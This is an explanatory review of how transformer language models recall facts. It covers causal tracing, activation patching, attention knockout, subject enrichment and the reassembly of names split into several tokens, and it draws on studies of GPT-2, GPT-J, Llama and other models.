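# How language models recall facts, and how the mechanism varies with the relation, the subject and the wording

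## What is factual recall, and how do researchers look inside it?

Factual recall is what a language model does when it completes a sentence with knowledge that the sentence does not contain. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a model that has learned the fact continues with "France". The model does not look the answer up in a database, so the answer has to come from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Factual recall is a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained neural networks. It suits experiments because the answer is usually one checkable word, and researchers can change one part of the question while keeping the rest the same.

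The unit of study is the fact triple. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as (s, r, o), which stands for subject, relation and object, as in (Eiffel Tower, located in country, France). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. The relation is abstract and can be worded in many ways. Each wording with a slot for the subject, such as "[X] is in the country of", is called a template.

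*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this same example and lists two kinds of wrong answer. "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave" are things the model associates with the Eiffel Tower, but they don't fit the relation. "Pakistan", "China" and "Sudan" fit the relation but belong to other subjects. "France" fits both the subject and the relation, so a model that reliably produces it must somehow be using both. Most research on factual recall concerns how and where models combine the two.

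### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all of this work studies transformers that generate text from left to right. Such a model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models used in much of the early work, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A rare name can take several tokens. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J.

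Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head copies information from one token position to another: for each position it computes a set of weights over the available positions and brings back a weighted mix of what it finds there. An MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position without looking at any other. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at one position as a plain sum:

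vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Components only add to it, so the vector after the last layer is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers contributed. Because MLP layers process each position separately, only attention heads can carry information from "Tower" to the "of" at the end of the prompt.

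Attention also runs in one direction, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. When the model processes "Tower", it has no access to "country of" later in the prompt. The vector at "Tower" is therefore the same whether the words that follow concern the country, the architect or the height, and any attributes that gather there must do so without information about which one is needed. If the relation comes first, as in "The country that is home to the Eiffel Tower is", the vector at "Tower" can depend on it.

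The model makes its prediction from the top vector at the last token of the prompt, called the final position. A matrix turns this vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "France" has the highest score, the model has the fact right. When the object is longer than one token, experimenters commonly score only its first token, so "Wash" counts as "Washington".

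### Reading a vector as words

The model applies its scoring matrix only to the top layer, but a researcher can also apply it to earlier layers. This method is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Multiplying the vector at "of" after some middle layer by the matrix gives a ranked list of tokens, as though the model had stopped at that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows when "France" first ranks highest. The method works because the residual stream is a sum and the map from it to the scores is close to linear. It also works at other positions. Geva and colleagues used it at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower", to see which attributes the subject's vector contains.

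The lens picks up only what already has the form of a next-token prediction. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that a vector can hold many pieces of information unrelated to the immediate next token. If "France" is missing from the list, a later layer may still be able to extract it. If "France" appears in the list for some position, the model may not be using it, since the answer could reach the final position by another route.

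Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a single component. The top vector is a sum, so the score of "France" is too (setting aside a normalization step that rescales the vector), and researchers can calculate how much a given attention head added to it. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it drew from, so Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution into a part from the subject tokens and a part from the relation tokens. They also compare the scores of the wrong answers. A head that raises the scores of "France", "Paris" and "iron" is responding to the Eiffel Tower, whereas one that raises the scores of "France", "Pakistan" and "Sudan" is responding to "country of".

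Direct attribution misses a head's indirect effects. If a head adds nothing to the score of "France" itself but produces a vector that a later head uses, it gets a value near zero, however much the answer depends on it. Chughtai and colleagues also warn that the split by source token could mislead in longer prompts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens.

### Changing a vector and watching the answer

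To learn whether a model uses the information in a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see how the output changes. Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), replaces the vector with one saved from a different prompt. For example, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and save its internal vectors. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the country of", which gives "Italy". Finally, they run the Colosseum prompt again but overwrite one vector, such as the one at the last subject token after layer 15, with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Italy" towards "France", the saved vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A full experiment repeats the swap across layers and token positions.

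The results depend on which two prompts are compared. Swapping one landmark for another finds the components that handle the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds those that determine which attribute the model outputs. The method misses any component that does the same work in both runs, even if the model could not answer without it.

The direction of the transplant also matters. Researchers test whether a vector is *sufficient* to restore the answer by moving it from a run that gives the answer into one that doesn't. They test whether it is *necessary* by making the reverse move. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking either one destroys the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring one works,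 but breaking only one has no effect.

So a null result is hard to interpret, because the patched vector may hold only one of two pieces of information that the model needs. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In some models, there are also backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the replacement restored about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the disabled head look less than a third as important as it is.

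Causal tracing, the version that Meng and colleagues used, needs only one prompt and takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" normally, and the researcher saves every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens hides which landmark the prompt is about. The probability of "France" falls.
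3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one state, at one layer and one position, back to its clean value and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

The indirect effect (IE) of that state is the probability of the object *o* in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run:

IE = P(*o*, corrupted run with one state restored) − P(*o*, corrupted run)

The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. In an invented example, the model gives "France" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50. Restoring the state at "Tower" after layer 15 raises the probability to 0.35, so the indirect effect of that state is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, half the total. Restoring the state at "is" after the same layer gives 0.11, an indirect effect of 0.01. Restoring the state at the final position after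 the last layer returns the probability to 0.60, because the prediction depends on that vector alone, so the indirect effect is 0.50. The three indirect effects add up to 0.76, more than the total, because a late state already contains what the early ones passed on. Indirect effects therefore can't be read as shares of the total, and a large one does not mean that the fact is stored at that spot.

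Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. In the largest GPT-2, this cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47% over 1,000 facts that the model knew. They report that their results hold under several other ways of corrupting the subject, but that much weaker noise leaves too small a gap to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda cite later work in which even slightly weaker noise let the model recover the answer. The noise is added only to the subject, so the words "is in the country of" stay intact in all three runs. A component that responds only to those words produces the same output each time, and restoring it changes nothing. Causal tracing therefore shows how the model processes the subject but reveals little about how it processes the relation.

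Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find where information moves, rather than where it is located. They stop the final position from attending to chosen positions, such as the subject's tokens, by setting the corresponding attention weights to zero in every head. Then they measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They block a window of neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and repeat the test as they move the window from early layers to late ones. A sharp fall means that information needed for the answer moves from the chosen positions to the final one at about those layers. The method doesn't show what that information is. It also misses indirect routes, because blocking attention from "of" to "Tower" wouldn't stop information that had moved first from "Tower" to "country" and then to "of".

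### The prompts behind the results

ParaRel is the oldest of the three collections that supply most of the evidence. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built it to test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is worded differently, for instance "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". It has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. They started with one existing template per relation, added the correct ones from an automatically generated set of paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for more phrasings and wrote the rest themselves. They designed the templates for models such as BERT, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. A left-to-right model needs the blank at the end, so Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*,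 use templates that put the subject first and the object last, for seven of the relations.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel to test methods for editing a model's facts. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true triple with a false object to replace the true one, and adds paraphrases of the prompt and prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre when the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. Studies of recall use only the prompt (a typical template is "[X] plays the sport of") and the true object, and keep the cases that the model gets right. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 such queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Saynova and colleagues later audited the GPT-2 set and doubted that all of its queries involve recall.

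The LRE dataset, which Hernandez and colleagues assembled for their study of linear relational embeddings, covers more kinds of relation. Of its 47 relations, 26 are factual, with 9,696 examples, and the rest fall into smaller groups for common sense (fruits and their colours), language (adjectives and their antonyms) and social bias (occupations and genders). Each relation has a template, such as "[X] plays the", and the experiments usually put a few completed examples before it. Here too, researchers use only the examples that the model answers correctly, which for GPT-J leaves 4,652 of the factual ones.

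The definition of a correct answer varies between papers. Hernandez and colleagues require the right token to rank first, while Chughtai and colleagues, who wrote their own smaller set of prompts, accept it anywhere in the top ten. CounterFact derives from ParaRel, and 20 of the 26 factual relations in the LRE dataset come from CounterFact, so agreement among the three datasets is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

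Most of the prompts are short sentences for the model to complete with one fact, and researchers keep only those it completes correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts tested and do not establish how the model behaves on others. It is therefore an open question whether the process found on these prompts is behind all factual recall. The process might depend on the relation, the subject or the wording. Starting from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", researchers could change the relation by asking for the tower's architect, the subject by substituting a village water tower that the training text hardly mentions, or the wording by asking "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" or naming the relation before the subject. Experiments do not always separate these factors. For example, each relation has its own templates, so comparing two relations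 nearly always means comparing two wordings as well.

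## What is the standard account of how a model recalls a fact?

On the standard account, a language model recalls a fact in three steps. In subject enrichment, it gathers many attributes of the subject in the vector at the last subject token. In relation propagation, information about the relation moves to the final position. In attribute extraction, attention heads at the final position use that information to retrieve the requested attribute from the subject vector. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the vector at "Tower" gathers "Paris", "iron" and "France", the vector at "of" receives the information that the answer should be a country, and attention in a later layer moves "France" from "Tower" to "of".

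Most of this account comes from two papers on GPT-style models, from 2022 and 2023. Popovič and Färber (2026) call it canonical in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*.

### Where the subject's attributes gather

Meng and colleagues located enrichment with causal tracing. In the largest GPT-2, adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. As expected, states at the final position in the last layers were influential, but so were states at the last subject token in the middle layers. The effect of this second group peaked at layer 15 of 48, where restoring one vector recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss.

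Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately to learn which produced this effect. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more.

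They also asked whether restoring a vector in a low layer helps because the vector already contains the answer or because later MLP layers use it to produce the answer. They froze the MLP outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values and then restored the vector. In the lowest layers, restoring the vector lost its effect. In higher layers, it kept most of its effect, so by that point the effect no longer depended on the MLP layers. The change came at about layer 18. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change.

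From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer adds properties of the subject when it receives a vector identifying that subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. To test this, they built ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single layer.

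The traces looked similar in smaller versions of GPT-2, in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. But in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a clear effect at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, reports that freezing the attention outputs in GPT-J didn't shift the curve. The paper's explanation is that early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens and does not retrieve facts about it.

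Some facts don't follow the average pattern across 1,000 facts. When GPT-2 recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", so the model may have guessed a French city from a French title without recalling anything about her. In other prompts, no state inside the subject's name had much effect.

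The size of the peak also depends on the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment on the same model with 145 pairs of prompts, comparing noise with swapping one subject for another. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With the swap, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out from the neighbouring layers. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing by giving it inputs unlike those in its training, although they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. They also found that restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, produces a sharper peak than restoring layers one by one and adding up the effects. Because the swap is closer to normal use, there is better evidence that middle MLP layers contribute than that the contribution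 is concentrated in a few of them.

### How the requested attribute reaches the final position

The model also has to pick out the requested attribute from the accumulated result. Geva and colleagues studied this step in GPT-2 and GPT-J using attention knockout. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. When they blocked its attention to all the other tokens instead, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and the drop came from earlier layers. They concluded that the final position receives information about the relation first and the subject later, and they saw this order whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

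Two details affect how to read those numbers. Geva and colleagues counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation, including words such as "is" and "the". GPT-style models also rely heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, so blocking it harms the prediction in itself. When they left the first token unblocked, the largest fall from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the two peaks remained at different layers.

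The logit lens, applied at the last subject token, ranks the tokens in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top 50 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The attributes rate is the share of these 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. The tokens' initial vectors don't explain this, since averaging the initial vectors of a name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2. The attributes rate is a loose measure, because a word from a Wikipedia paragraph about Iron Man need not state a fact about him, but the steep rise still needs an explanation.

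Geva and colleagues traced the rise to the MLP layers. When they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Removing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. Both they and Meng and colleagues found that MLP layers at the last subject token were influential, but the layers Meng and colleagues identified were later in the network.

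For the last step, the researchers looked at what each attention layer adds to the final position. They counted an extraction event when the top-ranked token in that addition was the model's eventual answer. At least one such event occurred in 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens cut the GPT-2 figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens cut it to 31.5%, so extraction depends on both sources. It also depends on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector.

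Extraction does more than copy the most prominent attribute, since the right answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector and the attention layer moved it to rank 1. Some of the knowledge needed for extraction seems to lie in the attention heads. Geva and colleagues examined the heads' weights and found that, for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head directly mapped a token of the subject to the answer, as one head in GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". They presented this as evidence against the common belief that only MLP layers store facts.

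In almost a third of the GPT-2 queries, the model answered correctly without an extraction event, meaning that no attention layer ranked the answer first on its own. MLP layers at the final position account for some of these cases. In others, several components may each have raised the answer a little, which a test based on the top-ranked token would miss.

### When the relation and the subject take control

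In *Relation Before Entity*, a single-author workshop paper, Agarwal (2026) moved the final position's vector between prompts to find out what it represents at each layer, which knockout can't show. Agarwal calls the subject the *entity* because the prompts include word-form tasks, such as "The past tense of [X] is", as well as facts. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2.

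In the relation-transfer test, Agarwal ran the model on "The capital of France is" and replaced the vector at the final position with the one from "The official language of France is". The patch succeeded if the output changed from "Paris" to "French". In the entity-transfer test, the replacement vector came from "The capital of Japan is", and the patch succeeded if the output changed to "Tokyo". Agarwal repeated both tests at every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeded 40% and remained above 40% at the next tested layer.

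| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

In every model, relation information controlled the output 10 to 16 layers before entity information did, a gap of 31% to 44% of the network's depth. The order was the same at every threshold Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap varied. It shrank to 4 layers in Llama-3.2-3B at the 50% threshold and grew to 20 layers in Qwen2.5-3B at the 20% threshold.

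Both prompts in the relation-transfer test are about France, so an output of "French" is ambiguous. The patched vector may have carried the relation "official language of", which the model then applied to France, or the finished answer "French". The wrong-entity control separates these possibilities by taking the vector from "The official language of Japan is". The output should be "French" if the vector carries only the relation, since the model's own prompt is still about France, and "Japanese" if it carries the finished answer. At the layer where relation transfer peaked in each model, 79% to 86% of outputs were of the "French" type and at most 11% were of the "Japanese" type. In the middle layers, then, the final position mostly represents which kind of answer to give.

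Agarwal's both-change competition follows the same conflict through all the tested layers. The receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt for the language of Japan, and each output falls into one of four groups:

- "Paris" means that the patch changed nothing.
- "French" counts as a win for the relation.
- "Japanese" counts as a win for the entity.
- Anything else counts as mixed.

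The relation usually won in the middle layers, and the entity usually won in the late ones. In every model, the change came within two layers of the entity onset. The competition and the wrong-entity control use the same combination of prompts, so their agreement adds little independent support.

The label "entity wins" can also mislead, because the output counted under it is "Japanese", the complete answer to the donor prompt. If the late vector carried only the identity of Japan, the model would combine it with the relation in its own prompt and answer "Tokyo". The "Japanese" output fits attribute extraction, in which the final position receives the requested attribute. In late layers, vectors from unrelated prompts also replaced the output with the donor's answer in more than 90% of cases, so a late patch probably overwrites an answer the model has already reached.

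Agarwal tested whether entity information controlled the output late because it didn't exist earlier, using 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation and different entities. In the early and middle layers, patching the vector at the entity's own token, such as "France", gave the donor prompt's answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final position did so in only about 2.4%. In the late layers, patching the final position succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, and patching the entity token in 2% to 4%.

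The early figure is high partly because swapping a token's vector at the very bottom of the network amounts to swapping the word. The layer where this patch stops working is more informative. In the two Llama models, that happened around layers 18 to 22, after which the final position had already received the relevant information and no longer depended on "France". Agarwal therefore attributes the delay to the routing of information between positions.

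All eight of Agarwal's templates put the relation first and the entity just before the final word "is". The vector at "France" can therefore already reflect the request for a capital, so the experiment doesn't show whether that vector holds general information about France or "Paris" in particular. Five of the templates cover plurals, opposites and other word forms, which a model might handle differently from the facts in the other three (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols).

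### How firm each part is

The best-supported part of the standard account is the late transfer of information from the subject to the final position. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues repeated Geva and colleagues' knockout experiment on 672 CounterFact facts in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). Blocking this transfer in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and also in Mamba models, which carry information forward without attention.

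The evidence on when relation information propagates is more mixed. Endy and colleagues found that GPT-2 depends on the relation's tokens mainly in very early layers. The other transformers followed a similar pattern, but the Mamba models depended on those tokens mainly in late layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of recall in several languages, reports that relation and subject information both transfer in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts alike. That range is too broad to show which transfers first. Agarwal's tests on four small transformers support the order more directly.

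Subject enrichment has held up as an early process at the last subject token, but newer work makes it look less orderly. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B answered correctly. They froze the subject's vector at a given layer, so that all later layers received the same vector, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The subject's vector in Llama was therefore ready long before about layer 20, where Agarwal found that entity information controls the output in a model of the same size.

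Hochman and colleagues then searched for the shortest route through the layers that could still enrich the subject's vector. They kept the subject's real computation in some layers and fed the others vectors from a prompt about a different subject. The shortest they found took about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as one step. It skipped at least one layer in 33% of the Llama cases and 79% of the Qwen cases. In about 80% of cases, they also found another route through different, mostly deeper layers, though they caution that a model may never use these other routes in a normal run. In 44.5% of the Llama cases, the model lost the right answer when the layers after the end of the route received the finished vector but every earlier layer received a different subject's. The model must therefore sometimes read the subject's position before enrichment is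 complete, so enrichment and reading can overlap.

The claim that MLP layers do most of the enrichment generalizes least across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it for GPT models but found that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLP layers.

The account is also limited because it is based on prompts that the model answered correctly. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 continue a template and kept the case if the model named the right object before any other capitalised word. The model could pass this test without being confident of the fact. Some of the correct completions may therefore be good guesses, and the account provides little information about what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

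The evidence comes from short prompts, mostly from CounterFact, and from a few models that are small by current standards. Meng and colleagues traced models of up to 20 billion parameters, Geva and colleagues used two models of 1.5 and 6 billion, and Agarwal used models of 3 to 8 billion. Agarwal lists ordinary questions, longer contexts and free-form reasoning as untested.

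## How does a model recognise a name that is split into several tokens?

A left-to-right model can't connect the Space Needle with Seattle until it reaches "Needle", the first position from which attention can reach the whole name. At "Space", the prompt could still be about the film *Space Jam* or a space station, as *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) explains. This is why the standard account has the subject's attributes gather at the last subject token, and why editing methods such as ROME target it.

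Tokenizers make the task harder because they split text by how often strings occur, without regard to meaning. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four. The model has to merge the pieces of such a word or name before it can retrieve anything about it. Researchers call this merging detokenization.

The last token of a name is not always the decisive one. Feucht and colleagues note that a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff". Early identification may also explain why "Windows" mattered most when Meng and colleagues traced a fact about Windows Media Player. The model also processes each token without access to later ones, so the vector at "York" in "New York" is the same whether or not "Times" comes next, and the model has to treat "York" as a possible end of the name.

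### One vector for the whole name

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to the separate tokens once a name is complete. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a nearby token from one internal vector. For example, one probe is trained to predict "Star" from the vector at the next token, "Wars", after layer 5. They trained a probe for each layer and each distance to the predicted token, using 428,000 tokens of general text. They tested the probes on CounterFact prompts that the models answered correctly, 5,063 for Llama 2 7B and 5,495 for Llama 3 8B.

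Information about the current and preceding tokens faded gradually through the layers at most positions, but it dropped sharply in the early layers at the last subject token. The first and middle tokens of a name showed no comparable drop, and neither did single-token subjects. Feucht and colleagues call this drop token erasure, and also found it in ordinary multi-token words from Wikipedia. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't detect. The model still answers questions about *Star Wars*, so something in the vector must identify the film.

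Erasure is a poor test of whether a model treats a given string as a unit. Feucht and colleagues scored each token sequence by how much the probes' accuracy fell between layers 1 and 9 for tokens inside it, minus any fall for tokens outside it. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences it picked out were words or names.

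Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether one vector holds a whole word. They ran Llama 2 7B on text containing multi-token words and saved the vector at each word's last token. They put this vector into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice", in place of the word. If the model wrote out the whole word, the vector must have contained all of it. This worked for 64% of words at the best layers, 5 to 7, and failed at every layer for 22.6% of words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no unified representation of the words that failed, although the method could also miss one that exists in another form.

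They also made nonsense words by shuffling tokens between words. A classifier could tell real words from nonsense words with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last token, but with only 61% accuracy using the vector at the second-to-last token. This suggests that the model recognises a word when it is complete, rather than simply registering that its tokens often occur together.

### Attention gathers the tokens and MLP layers combine them

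Attention first has to bring information about "Space" to the position of "Needle". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of this step is visible in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without running the model on any text. They split the score that determines how strongly one token attends to another in the first layer into six terms. One term depends only on which two tokens are involved:

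affinity = (vector of current token × *W* × vector of earlier token) / (*σ*₁ × *σ*₂)

*W* is a matrix built from the weights of one attention head, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are scaling factors from the normalization step. Kamoda and colleagues calculated this affinity between a given current token and each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", the two tokens with the highest affinity in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

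To check this beyond a few examples, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well the affinities separate pairs of tokens that occur together in web text from pairs that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads. The terms that depend on position give more weight to nearby tokens, so together with the affinities they direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word or name. The analysis covers one layer of one small model, and it leaves open how the model ignores the preceding token when the current one is already a complete word.

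Kaplan and colleagues observed a matching pattern when they ran Llama 2 on 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first token. This attention then fell by up to 90% in later layers.

They then tested whether the MLP layers are necessary for the next step. They took country names that are single tokens, split each in two and asked the model for the capital. They used a version of the logit lens to find the MLP outputs that contained the whole country name, which came from about 5% of the layers, and removed them. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of MLP outputs at random. Most of the drop was therefore specific to the outputs that contained the name, though the experiment can't show whether the model used them only to recognise the country or also to retrieve its capital.

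Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, designed an experiment that separates the roles of attention and the MLP layers. They split single-token words into two pieces and compared the model's vector at the second piece with its vector for the intact word, near the top of the network. A similarity close to 1 meant that the model had put the word back together. For the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model predicted the same next token as for the intact word 78% of the time, against 24% for the lowest fifth. When Llama 2 received "advanced" as "advance" and "d", for instance, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

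The experiment rests on pairs of words that share one piece:

- "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share the second piece. The model reassembled "poor" well (0.91) and "error" badly (0.48). The vector at "or" starts out the same in both, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention.
- "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od" share the first piece. The model reassembled "folder" well (0.94) and "food" badly (0.51). Attention brings nearly the same information from "fo" in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second piece.

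Busigin and Pinter took one component's output at the second piece in the successful run, patched it into the failed run, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the words shared the second piece, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. When the words shared the first piece, patching the same attention output closed 1% of the gap, and the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%.

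Attention in layer 1 thus passes on which token came first, and the MLP layer combines this with the current token. The attention signal is weak and points only slightly in the direction of the intact word's vector. Three of the layer's heads supply most of it. The signal is also largely specific to split words. On the same measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but 6.2% for pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat".

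Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP step as retrieval from an internal dictionary. Busigin and Pinter dispute this because the reassembled word improved smoothly, with no threshold, as they scaled the layer 1 MLP output from zero to its normal size. But scaling a vector that the model had looked up would probably also produce a smooth change, so this test doesn't rule out a lookup.

### How many layers it takes

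Names often have more than two tokens. "Pietro Mennea", for example, has four. Busigin and Pinter extended their experiment to words they split into as many as six pieces, and repeated it for shorter splits in twelve models from eight families. They looked for the first layer at which patching the vector at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap. The table shows this layer for seven of the models.

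| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

In every model, attention passed on the earlier pieces and MLP layers then combined them. The depth at which this happened varied with positional encoding, which is how a model represents token order. GPT-2 and OPT add a learned vector for each position. Rotary encoding builds the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. For two-piece words, all six models with rotary encoding reached the 80% mark by layer 3, while the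 five with learned positions reached it between layers 5 and 10. Model size, tokenizer and training data didn't separate the models this way. Busigin and Pinter suspect that an attention head with direct access to relative distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, but they haven't tested this.

Words split into more pieces need more layers, but each extra piece adds fewer. In Llama 2, going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each piece after that added less than one. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all middle positions with those from a failed run, the similarity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

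*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* attributed the effect of early attention in GPT-J to assembling the subject's name, and the low numbers for GPT-J in the table fit that explanation. GPT-2 XL takes until layer 17 to assemble four-piece words, while Meng and colleagues found the causal-tracing peak for the last subject token at layer 15. Some of that peak may come from name assembly, because noise on the subject's tokens disrupts assembly as well as the retrieval of attributes.

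### Names that have no token of their own

Busigin and Pinter's method compares each split word with its intact version, so it works only for words that also exist as a single token. They acknowledge that detokenization probably matters most for rare words, technical terms and proper names, which have no single-token version, and they leave open whether the same two stages handle them. The ablations by Kaplan and colleagues have the same limitation, since they also used single-token words that the researchers had split. Their repetition test did use natural multi-token words, but it shows only that the model represents the whole word, not how that representation forms.

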